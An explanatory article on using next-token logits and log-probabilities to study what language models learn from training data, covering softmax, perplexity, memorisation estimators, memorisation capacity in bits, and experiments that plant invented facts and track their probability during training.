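# Comparing next-token logits to find out what a language model learned from a corpus

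## Logits, probabilities and the comparison of two models

A language model gives every possible next word in a text a score, called a logit. Training the model on a corpus changes these scores. Researchers can run the same passages through the model before and after training and subtract the old scores from the new ones to see which words and associations the training strengthened. They have used these differences to identify the subject of a training corpus they had not seen. Researchers also use related comparisons of probabilities to track how a model learns invented facts, or to test whether a particular document was in the training data.

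A higher score is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because a word can become more likely without the model having learned any fact about the thing the word names.

### How a model scores text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with the preceding space attached. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read or produce. English words mostly take one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Every token has an index number. One of the numbers in the textbook's sample prompt is 104,807, so that vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand entries. "Cake", "cake" and "cake" with a leading space can be separate entries with separate scores, so a search for the word has to include all of them.

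The context is the sequence of tokens so far. From it the model computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary, a number that may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z(w)) over all tokens w in the vocabulary)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

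The software writes text by picking a token, adding it to the context and repeating. It can pick the most likely token every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Many systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens even more likely.

Scoring a text that already exists requires no picking. The model reads the text, and at each position the researcher notes the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Since the product quickly becomes tiny, people add logarithms instead:

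log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token n | all earlier tokens)

A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the model predicted the text better. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the text's log-probability is −0.69 − 0.69 − 2.30 − 2.30, or about −5.99.

Longer texts have lower log-probabilities simply because they are longer, so researchers often report perplexity, which corrects for length:

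perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / n)

For the four-token text, this gives a perplexity of 4.47. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among four or five tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Because n counts tokens, perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, as Jurafsky and Martin warn. A model and its further-trained version normally share a vocabulary, which removes this difficulty and allows their logits to be subtracted token by token.

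### What training does to the scores

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous corpus, mostly text from the web. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and solve problems with checkable answers. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new data. In a comparison of two models, the base model is the one before the training under study, whatever stages it went through earlier. The fine-tuned model is the one after that training, and the target corpus is the text used in it. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can follow a single token's logit throughout training.

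Pretraining, and fine-tuning of the same kind, minimises a loss that at each position is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Gradient descent on this loss pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the token already had, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. The push on the correct token's logit is therefore strong when the token was surprising and almost zero when the model already expected it.

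Training changes weights that all contexts share, so it also shifts logits in contexts unrelated to the training text. A comparison can therefore use probe text unrelated to the target corpus. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking, which may then assign a higher probability to "cake" in passages about something else.

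### A three-token example

Suppose the context is "The children were playing in", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and fine-tuning on baking documents raises the logit of "cake" by 2.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 86.7% | 3 | 78.7% |
| sand | 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 10.7% |
| cake | −1 | 1.6% | 1 | 10.7% |

Before training, the three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. The exponential for "cake" is 0.37, so its probability is 0.37 divided by 23.17, or 1.6%. After training, the exponential for "cake" is 2.72 and the total is 25.52, so its probability is 10.7%.

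"Cake" is now nearly seven times as likely, but it is still not the most likely token. Software that always picks the most likely token writes "the" both before and after fine-tuning, so its output doesn't change. Random sampling can show the change, but ten draws from the fine-tuned model still contain no "cake" about a third of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cake" is only 1.8%. Sampled text can therefore hide a large change, especially for rare tokens. A token that goes from one in a million to about seven in a million has the same logit increase of 2, but nobody will find that by reading samples. Kocher and colleagues build on this point by supposing that fine-tuning mostly re-weights what a model could already do, so shifts may be clear in the logits while the output looks ordinary.

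A token's probability can also change when its logit does not, because all the probabilities have to add up to 1. The probability of "sand" fell from 11.7% to 10.7%, although its logit stayed the same, because the probability of "cake" rose. The effect can be much larger. If training had raised the logit of "the" by 2 instead, the probability of "cake" would have dropped from 1.6% to 0.2% with no change in its own logit. A researcher who looked only at that probability might have concluded that the training suppressed talk of cake.

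It may seem to follow that one should trust logits and ignore probabilities. But logits have a quirk of their own. Add a constant c to every logit in a context, and each exponential gets multiplied by exp(c), on the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction alike:

exp(z(v) + c) / sum of exp(z(w) + c) = exp(c) · exp(z(v)) / (exp(c) · sum of exp(z(w))) = P(v)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. A fine-tuned model with logits of 2, 0 and 0 would therefore give the same probabilities as the one in the table with 3, 1 and 1, but the logit differences would be −1, −1 and +1 instead of 0, 0 and +2. In both cases "cake" gained 2 relative to each of the other tokens. The probabilities determine only these relative changes, so whether the logit of "sand" changed depends on the choice of constant.

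A token's logit difference is therefore meaningful only relative to those of other tokens in the same context. One can rank the tokens within each context by how much their logits rose, as Kocher and colleagues do, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the order. One can also compare log-probabilities. The change in a token's log-probability equals its logit difference minus an amount that is the same for every token in that context (0.10 in the table, so "cake" gains 1.90 and the other two lose 0.10 each). Subtracting one token's change from another's cancels this shared amount.

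### How much of the scores an outsider can see

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and record every logit. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, but developers of closed models keep them private and let outsiders use the models only through a website or an API, an interface for other programs.

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* sets a limit of 20 tokens and warns that support for its options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens, and the rest returned only text.

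A short list of top tokens seriously limits what a researcher can find out about what a corpus taught. A token can climb from rank 5,000 to rank 50 without appearing in either model's top 20. The researcher then knows only that its log-probability was no higher than the lowest one on each list. If a model returns only text, the researcher has to estimate probabilities by sampling many times and counting. In the example, a hundred draws from each model would contain "cake" about twice before training and eleven times after, which is enough to notice, but a one-in-a-million token would require millions of draws.

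A few log-probabilities can often detect that a model has changed, which is a simpler task than finding out what it learned. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some by a single step of fine-tuning on one example. They sent each model the prompt "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log-probabilities over ten requests. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The log-probability test reached 0.915, and a test that compared 50-token samples of text reached 0.670. A test based on answers to multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878, and its margin of error overlapped with that of the log-probability test, but it used about 210,000 input tokens compared with 28. None of these tests shows what the model learned.

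The same experiments showed that identical requests to a hosted service return slightly different logits. This happens because the service processes each request together with other people's and may send successive requests to different hardware. A small difference between "before" and "after" may therefore be noise, so researchers have to average over repeated requests. A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, though no provider confirmed any of them. The comparison also requires the old version to still be available. OpenAI lists shutdown dates in 2026 for dozens of its models, after which nobody outside the company can collect the "before" logits.

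### Why one average is not enough

A single number for the whole comparison, such as the change in perplexity on a large text, can miss large differences at individual tokens because they can cancel out. In the four-token text from earlier, one model gave the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A second model that gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same perplexity, 4.47, although the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of five at every token.

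*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared pairs of models on about 80 million words, looking for groups of similar words in similar contexts where one model consistently predicted better. Llama-7B and OLMo-7B had nearly identical perplexities per word (9.856 and 9.803), but comparisons between the Llama and OLMo families found more distinct groups than any others. OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and certain uses of HTML, while Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and runs of tabs.

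Their comparison of Llama-7B with its own chat version is closer to the present subject, since the only difference there is further training. The chat version had a much worse perplexity, 13.911, but it predicted better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two models, including certain stock phrases and grammatical constructions. From the averages alone, the extra training would seem to have done only damage. The exact counts deserve some caution, because they depend on the method's settings and on labels that another language model wrote and the researchers corrected. The groups do seem to reflect real habits, since Tjuatja and Neubig correctly predicted in six of eight cases which of the larger 13B models would use a given string more often when writing freely.

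A narrow target corpus makes the averaging problem worse. If training raises the log-probability of one token in ten thousand by 5, a huge gain for that token, the perplexity of the whole text falls by only 0.05%.

### Three meanings of "learned"

Suppose the target corpus contains the invented sentence "The Lindqvist bakery in Umeå opened in 1911." Saying that the trained model "learned" this sentence could mean different things.

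Saying that a model learned a sentence could mean that it reproduces the exact wording. Given the first few words, the model supplies the rest, and the log-probability of the sentence is much closer to zero than that of a paraphrase. Models do sometimes reproduce training data, and Jurafsky and Martin note that attackers can extract names, phone numbers and addresses from them. But a model that can recite a sentence may still fail to answer a question about it.

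Saying that a model learned a fact could also mean that the fact survives rephrasing. When asked what year the Lindqvist bakery in Umeå opened, the model gives "1911" a higher probability than "1910" or "1912", even in several wordings that never occurred in the corpus. The useful measure is the gap between the logits of the right answer and plausible wrong ones in the same context, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every logit. If the logits of all years rise by the same amount relative to other tokens, the model has learned that a year belongs there, but not which one.

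These changes could also mean only that a word or a style has become more likely. "Bakery" now scores higher after "We walked to the", whether or not the model has learned anything about Umeå or 1911. Kocher and colleagues found a clear case in a model trained on synthetic documents containing false claims about cake baking and about comments in computer code. The tokens that rose most on their probe text included "Cake" and "culinary", as expected, but also a cluster of almost entirely capitalized fragments, such as "ANY" and "ATERIAL". They traced these to the headings of the training documents. If a control rules out other causes, such a rise is good evidence of what the training text looked like and what it was about, but it does not show that the model adopted any of the claims.

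## What a change in probability can prove

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on a large collection of pages about Swedish bakeries, and the average log-probability per token of one of those pages rises from −3.0 to −2.2. The rise shows that training changed the model's predictions, but not that the model stored anything from that page. The other pages share vocabulary, style and background facts with it, so training on them alone would also have raised its log-probability, as it would for a bakery page that was never in the collection.

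Measuring how much training on the page improved the model's predictions of it requires knowing how well the model would have predicted the page after training on everything else. Researchers can't observe this for a model that did train on the page, so they have to estimate it, and their estimates depend heavily on the comparison they choose.

### Memorisation as a counterfactual

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text:

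memorisation = log P(text) after training with the text − log P(text) after the same training without it

Counterfactual memorisation is the log-probability a model gives a text after training, minus the log-probability it would have given if that text had been left out of training. It is called counterfactual because the second term describes a training run that did not happen. A plain before-and-after comparison subtracts the log-probability before training instead, so it counts every general improvement in the model as memorisation.

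Some common tests leave out the counterfactual. If a model can continue a training text word for word from its opening, people often call the text memorised. This assumes that the model couldn't have done it without training on the text. Lesci and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for long, complex strings but not for short or simple ones. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models can probably do whether or not that exact list was in their training data.

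The most direct solution is to train the model again without the text, but this takes a lot of compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) did it for 50 short passages in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. Their model had only 124 million parameters, and they had to train a separate one for each passage and each random seed. Two training runs also differ by chance, for instance in their starting weights, so researchers have to average over many runs. Lesci and colleagues object that such an average describes a model design in general rather than the particular model under study.

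### Held-out text as the control

Held-out text offers a way around retraining. If chance alone decided which texts went into training, the held-out texts should on average behave as the trained ones would have behaved without training on them. The simplest estimate, the difference estimator, compares the two groups after training:

difference estimate = (trained text, after) − (held-out text, after)

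Each term is an average log-probability over many texts. If texts are assigned at random to the training and held-out sets, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. In practice the two sets may differ from the start, because developers sometimes remove duplicates only from the training set or choose unusually hard texts for the held-out set. The estimate of memorisation then includes this initial difference.

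Lesci and colleagues therefore prefer the difference-in-differences estimator, a standard tool in econometrics, which compares how much each group changed:

difference-in-differences estimate = (trained text, after − before) − (held-out text, after − before)

If the log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.2 on the trained text and from −3.0 to −2.7 on the held-out text, the gains are 0.8 and 0.3, so 0.5 of the 0.8 is memorisation. A rise of 0.5 makes a token about 1.65 times as likely. The difference estimator also gives 0.5 here, because both groups started at −3.0. If the held-out text had been harder and gone from −3.4 to −3.1, the difference estimator would have given 0.9, while difference-in-differences would still have given 0.5.

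Comparing changes usually reduces noise as well. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and subtracting each text's starting score removes much of this variation. Lesci and colleagues show that, if all the scores have the same variance, comparing changes gives a less noisy estimate than the simple difference when a text's scores before and after training have a correlation above 0.5. The correlation is likely to be that high because the same text is scored both times.

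The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the trained texts would have improved by the same average amount as the held-out texts if the model had not trained on them. The two groups may start at different levels. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the same text in the training data would violate this assumption, because it would already have raised the "before" score. To reduce this risk, Lesci and colleagues used a version of their training data without duplicates.

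In fine-tuning, a badly chosen control can easily violate the parallel trends assumption. Suppose the researcher uses general web pages as the held-out text for the bakery corpus, and fine-tuning makes the model slightly worse at predicting them, from −3.0 to −3.1. The estimate is then 0.9, which includes 0.3 from learning about bakery pages in general and 0.1 from forgetting unrelated material. To avoid this, someone has to set aside a random part of the target corpus before training. An outsider studying a finished model can only do the comparison properly if the developer made and published such a split.

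The model also learned the 0.3 that the subtraction removes from the corpus. If a hundred pages mention that the Lindqvist bakery opened in 1911, the model will predict "1911" better on a held-out page that also mentions it, and the subtraction removes that gain. Counterfactual memorisation measures what a model learned from individual texts, so finding out what it learned from the whole corpus requires both the difference and the part that was subtracted.

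### What the Pythia models retained

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits the method because its developers published the training data, the order in which the models trained on it, and a checkpoint for every thousand training steps. The researchers sampled about 100 training texts from each thousand steps, plus 2,000 held-out texts, and recorded the log-probability of each text at every checkpoint in the first epoch, or full pass through the data. This let them track how strongly a model memorised a group of texts when it trained on them, and how much of that memorisation remained later.

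The immediate effect was strongest for texts read early in training, and it rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Much of the effect then faded before levelling off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the epoch, at step 95,000, many groups no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The remaining effect was largest for the last texts the model had read. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the large steps early in training overwrite older information, while the small steps near the end do not.

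Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern over time was similar across sizes, so the 410-million-parameter model's pattern predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's fairly well.

With only 100 texts per group, a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that nothing remained. But it means that a model can train on a text and end up with no measurable trace of it, so a researcher who finds no memorisation can't conclude that the text was absent from the training data.

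Pythia's developers expected models to memorise texts seen later in training more than earlier ones, but found no difference in their first experiments. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, recounts how Lesci and colleagues and then Kuditipudi and colleagues, in 2026, confirmed this expectation with better methods. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) also found that texts seen later in training tended to be easier to identify as training texts.

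These estimates hold for groups of texts, not for single ones. If two trained texts gain 1.1 and 0.5, subtracting the average held-out gain of 0.3 leaves 0.8 and 0.2, so the model seems to have memorised the first text four times as strongly. But perhaps the first text was full of stock phrases and would have gained 0.6 from the rest of the training anyway, while the second was so unusual that it would have gained nothing. In that case, the model memorised both equally, by 0.5. The average over the two texts is right in either case, but we can't tell from the held-out texts which case is true.

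### Counting memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, approach the same problem through data compression. A program that uses a language model to compress a text needs about −log₂ P(text) bits to store it, so a better prediction means a smaller file. (The log-probabilities above use natural logarithms, and one unit of those equals 1.44 bits.) They divide what a model contains about its training data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the specific dataset. The reference model stands for the general knowledge:

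unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the trained model, or zero if this is negative

If a text takes 120 bits to compress with the reference model and 90 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If it takes 130 bits with the trained model, the amount memorised is zero, not −10, because someone who had both models would use the reference model to compress the text, and the trained model would save them nothing.

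Nobody knows the ideal reference for ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so the number of bits a sequence takes without memorisation is known exactly, and every bit saved must come from memorising that sequence. As the number of sequences grows, the total number of memorised bits rises until it reaches a maximum, which is the model's capacity. For GPT-style models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could memorise roughly 450 megabytes. The version published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, under the slightly different title *How much can language models memorize?*, has the same figure.

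On ordinary text, they found that models memorise until their capacity is full. With still larger datasets, unintended memorisation falls and the models begin to generalise. This finding compares models trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show the order of events within a single training run, which seems to be closer to the reverse. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, medical cases and invented job applications. Their results suggest that a model first learns what the examples have in common and then, if training continues, the details of each. Memorisation kept rising until the models had trained for about ten times as many epochs as they needed to reach their best predictions on held-out text.

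Newer studies put the capacity much lower. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels, estimates about 0.8. Both confirm that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Training time explains some of the difference between estimates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues closely, but fine-tuned an already trained model of 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure of 3.6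 therefore looks sound for small models trained for a very long time on random tokens, but it doesn't apply to every model and every kind of data.

Even a low figure leaves plenty of room for a typical fine-tuning corpus. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Tan and colleagues estimate that a common type of adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 80 million bits. A corpus of 10 million tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0 takes about 43 million bits to store in full. Such an adapter would have room to memorise the corpus without generalising, so a researcher who compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning should expect a mix of memorisation and general learning.

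Pretraining is different, because the corpus is far larger than the model can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest Pythia model could store 43 billion bits, but it trained on 207 billion tokens, so it could memorise at most about 0.2 bits per token on average. Morris and colleagues give a scaling law that uses a model's capacity and the size of its dataset to predict how well a test can tell training texts from unseen ones by their loss. For current models, which train on far more data than they can store, the law predicts that such a test does no better than guessing on an average text.

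The natural variation between texts makes a small gain hard to see. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used Pythia's random split between training and test documents as a controlled experiment and found that the two groups differed little compared with the variation across datasets. A test can remove much of this variation by comparing each text's loss with its loss under other models. Hayes and colleagues did this with 128 reference models for each model size they tested. The probability that a training text scored higher than an unseen one was between 0.55 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The pessimistic prediction therefore applies to tests that use only the target model's loss, not to every membership test. But even with this much computation, the test had only modest success.

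### How the choice of reference changes the answer

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most measures of memorisation take a text's log-probability under the trained model and subtract its log-probability under some reference. The references they consider are a uniform guess over the vocabulary, a general language model, and a model with the same design and training procedure that was trained on the other half of the corpus. The table applies this subtraction to a 100-token bakery page whose log-probability after fine-tuning is −2.2 per token, with the base model as the general language model.

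| Reference | Log-probability per token under the reference | Advantage of the fine-tuned model | Bits for the whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess among 50,000 tokens | −10.82 | 8.62 | 1,244 |
| Base model | −3.0 | 0.8 | 115 |
| Model fine-tuned on the other half of the corpus | −2.7 | 0.5 | 72 |

The same page and the same fine-tuned model yield from 72 to 1,244 bits of "memorisation", depending on the baseline. The figure includes everything the model learned about English if the baseline is a uniform guess. Using the base model instead removes that but leaves in what the fine-tuned model learned about bakeries in general. This is equivalent to a plain before-and-after comparison. Using the model trained on the other half removes both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prove that the average result with this last baseline equals the generalisation gap, the loss on held-out text minus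 the loss on training text. In the example this is 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5, the same as the difference-in-differences estimate.

One of their experiments shows what remains after this last subtraction. They trained models to work out a "portal number" for invented job applicants from details in each applicant's file, using a hidden rule that ranged from a simple lookup table to a complicated formula. They then gave the models only the applicant's name and application number. Models that could learn the rule had memorised almost nothing, but with the harder rules, which they couldn't learn, they had linked each number to the applicant instead. So the measure seems to pick out what a model can't derive from a general pattern.

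A reference model can also predict the text too well. In the earlier example, the trained model needed 90 bits and the reference needed 120. If a larger reference model needed only 80 bits, either because it predicts text better in general or because its own training data included the text, the measured memorisation would drop from 30 bits to zero without any change in the trained model.

The rule that turns negative values into zero can make the measure of memorisation too low or too high. Tan and colleagues found that pretrained models are worse than a uniform guess at predicting random tokens, because their predictions favour real language. One of their models needed 1,068 bits on average to encode a sequence that a uniform guess can encode in 704. If fine-tuning reduced this to 720 bits, the measure would still give zero despite the 348-bit reduction, because 720 is still more than 704.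 With ordinary text, the measure can be too high. If chance makes the encoding of one text 10 bits shorter and that of another 10 bits longer, the true total is zero, but the measure counts only the first and reports 10 bits of memorisation.

For tasks without an exact reference, Tan and colleagues used a held-out control. They fine-tuned adapters on 2,000 three-digit additions and compared the bits saved on those answers with the bits saved on 2,000 held-out ones, a difference-in-differences measured in bits. To test the control, they trained further adapters on additions from neither set, which should have shown no gap. For ordinary fine-tuning, the gap was 215 bits with the real adapters. With the control adapters it was 22 bits, which is within the margin of error of zero. For reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the gaps were 113 bits and 55 bits. Almost half of the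 apparent memorisation under reinforcement learning therefore did not come from having seen the answers, and was probably due to one set being slightly easier than the other. Researchers should run this check where practical, since even a random split can be uneven.

The result also depends on when the comparison is made. When a model trains on the same corpus for many epochs, its predictions on held-out text first improve and then get worse. Suppose the held-out text's score peaks at −2.7 and later falls to −2.9, while the trained text's score is −2.2. The counterfactual measure gives 0.7, but 0.2 of that comes only from the worse predictions on the held-out text. Ghosh and colleagues propose comparing with the best score a text reaches without being in the training data, here −2.7, which gives 0.5. They call this measure contextual memorisation, and prove that it never starts earlier or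 scores higher than counterfactual memorisation.

They also showed that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an artificial language and followed three strings that occurred at different frequencies in the training data. Judged by a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first, in epoch 6, and the others in epochs 10 and 12. But by both the counterfactual and the contextual measure, it memorised the rarest string first. Frequent strings share more of their structure with the rest of the language, so the model could predict them fairly well without having seen them, and training on them took longer to make a difference.

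Tiwari and colleagues use a measure that needs no second model. They divide the probability of a passage's ending after its own opening by the ending's average probability after other openings from the training data. "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by", but it is a common placeholder and fairly likely elsewhere too, which lowers the ratio. On their 50 retrained passages, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In large Llama and OPT models, they found that 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would have labelled as memorised were merely common. This is good evidence that word-for-word reproduction overstates memorisation. However, the ratio is not a full substitute for the counterfactual. "Paris" is far more likely after "The capital of France is" than after a random opening, but a model would predict it without having trained on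 that sentence.

If pages in both halves of the corpus state that the Lindqvist bakery opened in 1911, a reference model trained on the other half learns the fact too, and the difference between the two models is close to zero. This correctly measures what the model learned from one page, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the fact from the corpus as a whole. Testing whether the corpus was the source requires a reference model trained on the same corpus with every statement of the fact removed, which is easiest when the researchers invented the fact and inserted it themselves.

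## Planting known facts and following their probability

Researchers who invent a fact and add it to the training data know that the model had no other source for it. They also know how many times the model trained on it, in what wording and at which steps. This lets them follow the fact's log-probability through training and trace a sudden change to a particular exposure.

### How a model gains and loses an invented fact

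Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used 120 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister called Zorgon. For each passage they prepared 15 test sentences, or probes, and measured the log-probability of each probe's final phrase. The 1,800 probes are divided equally among three kinds.

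Exact-wording probes are sentences copied from the passage, such as one in which Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". Paraphrase probes reword these sentences but keep the ending, as in "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership". Combination probes require the model to combine information from several sentences, and they share as few words with the passage as possible.

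Chang and colleagues used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose developers publish the training data, its order and many checkpoints. Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining from these checkpoints with the original data and settings, but replaced a small part of some batches (the text processed in one training step, here about 4 million tokens) with the invented passages. The model trained on 40 of the passages ten times each in identical wording, with 100 steps between exposures. It trained on another 40 equally often, but in a new paraphrase each time, and on the last 40 only once. After 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 more on ordinary text.

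A passage takes several steps to have its full effect, because the training algorithm carries part of each weight change over into later steps. The researchers therefore looked for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of an exposure, and defined two measures, which they call effectivity and retainability:

immediate gain = log P(ending) at the peak − log P(ending) just before the exposure

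retention after t steps = (log P(ending) t steps after the last peak − log P(ending) before the first exposure) / (log P(ending) at the last peak − log P(ending) before the first exposure)

Suppose an ending has a log-probability of −9 before the first exposure, −5 at the last peak and −7 some time later. Retention is then 2/4, or 50%. The loss looks larger in terms of probability, because the ending goes from being about 55 times as likely as it was before the first exposure to only about 7 times as likely.

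Taking the highest of 50 values slightly overstates the immediate gain, because random fluctuation alone would lift some values above the starting point. This probably matters little when comparing conditions, because it affects all of them.

In every condition, the log-probability jumped after an exposure and then declined. The jump was largest for exact wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. When exposures were repeated, a new jump came before the last gain had disappeared, so the gains added up. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact through many small increases, each of which is partly lost. They think the fact appears in the model's output once its accumulated probability is high enough.

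Exact repeats produced larger jumps than rephrased passages on all three kinds of probe, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, both groups had gained about the same. Rephrasing nearly closed the gap between exact-wording and paraphrase probes. A large gap therefore suggests that a model has learned a particular string of words better than the fact it expresses. Each condition used a different set of 40 passages, so some of the difference could come from the passages themselves.

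The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model. But more pretraining didn't increase the immediate gain. Checkpoints trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens all gained about the same amount.

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that checkpoints from late in pretraining learned less from a slightly modified version of the same passages. They trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts, inserted each passage ten times, and measured the relative improvement on the probes over the whole run. The later checkpoints also lost more of their performance on general benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, since Chang and colleagues measured the jump right after an exposure and Kim and colleagues measured what was left at the end. The two studies also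 used different training text and settings. At the least, one base model can learn less than another from the same corpus.

### How fast the gain fades

Retention fell roughly in a straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak:

change in retention between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a is the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. For exact-wording probes in the 7B model's 500-billion-token checkpoint, a was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after rephrased repeats. The model therefore loses about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fastest early on.

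The 7B model forgot rephrased passages more slowly in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three checkpoints and three kinds of probe. One comparison was a tie, and in the other, which used combination probes at the last checkpoint, the model forgot rephrased passages faster.

If the line for exact wording and identical repeats continued to zero, the entire gain would disappear after about 105 billion more tokens. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact that recurs less often than some threshold like this, because each gain disappears before the fact appears again. This could explain why models do poorly on rare facts. But they followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the 105 billion figure is a long extrapolation.

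With batches one-sixteenth as large, the immediate gain was greater but was estimated to disappear completely after only about 3 billion tokens. Fine-tuning often uses small batches, so a fact planted early in a run may fade considerably if the rest of the run is about something else. A comparison made right after the exposure would give a very different result from one made at the end.

### From a higher probability to a correct answer

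Chang and colleagues didn't test whether their models could state the invented facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did, in *Train Once, Answer All*, using four of the same texts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Another language model paraphrased each text 10,000 times, and they wrote four specific questions about each original text. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the average probability of the right answers and adjusted how many paraphrases to insert next, so that the average would rise steadily from 0 to 0.08.

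The average probability reached 0.05 by the end of training, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. A low probability can correspond to usable knowledge because a model can still answer correctly if every alternative is less likely. These figures come from one model and very few texts, so they don't provide a general conversion from probability to accuracy. They also don't show whether a model that gives the planted answer treats it as true.

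The inserted text came to 26 million tokens, only 0.012% of the training data but a lot of text for four short passages. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text, and that their algorithm varied the number of exposures throughout.

An invented fact can also become more likely because the model has learned the style of the invented texts. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a dataset of made-up events and reports that training on it made the model better at predicting held-out text and answering questions. But some of the results suggested that the model was relying on what the fictional texts had in common rather than on individual facts. Chang and colleagues used all 120 of their passages for training, so they had no held-out passages in the same style with which to measure this effect.

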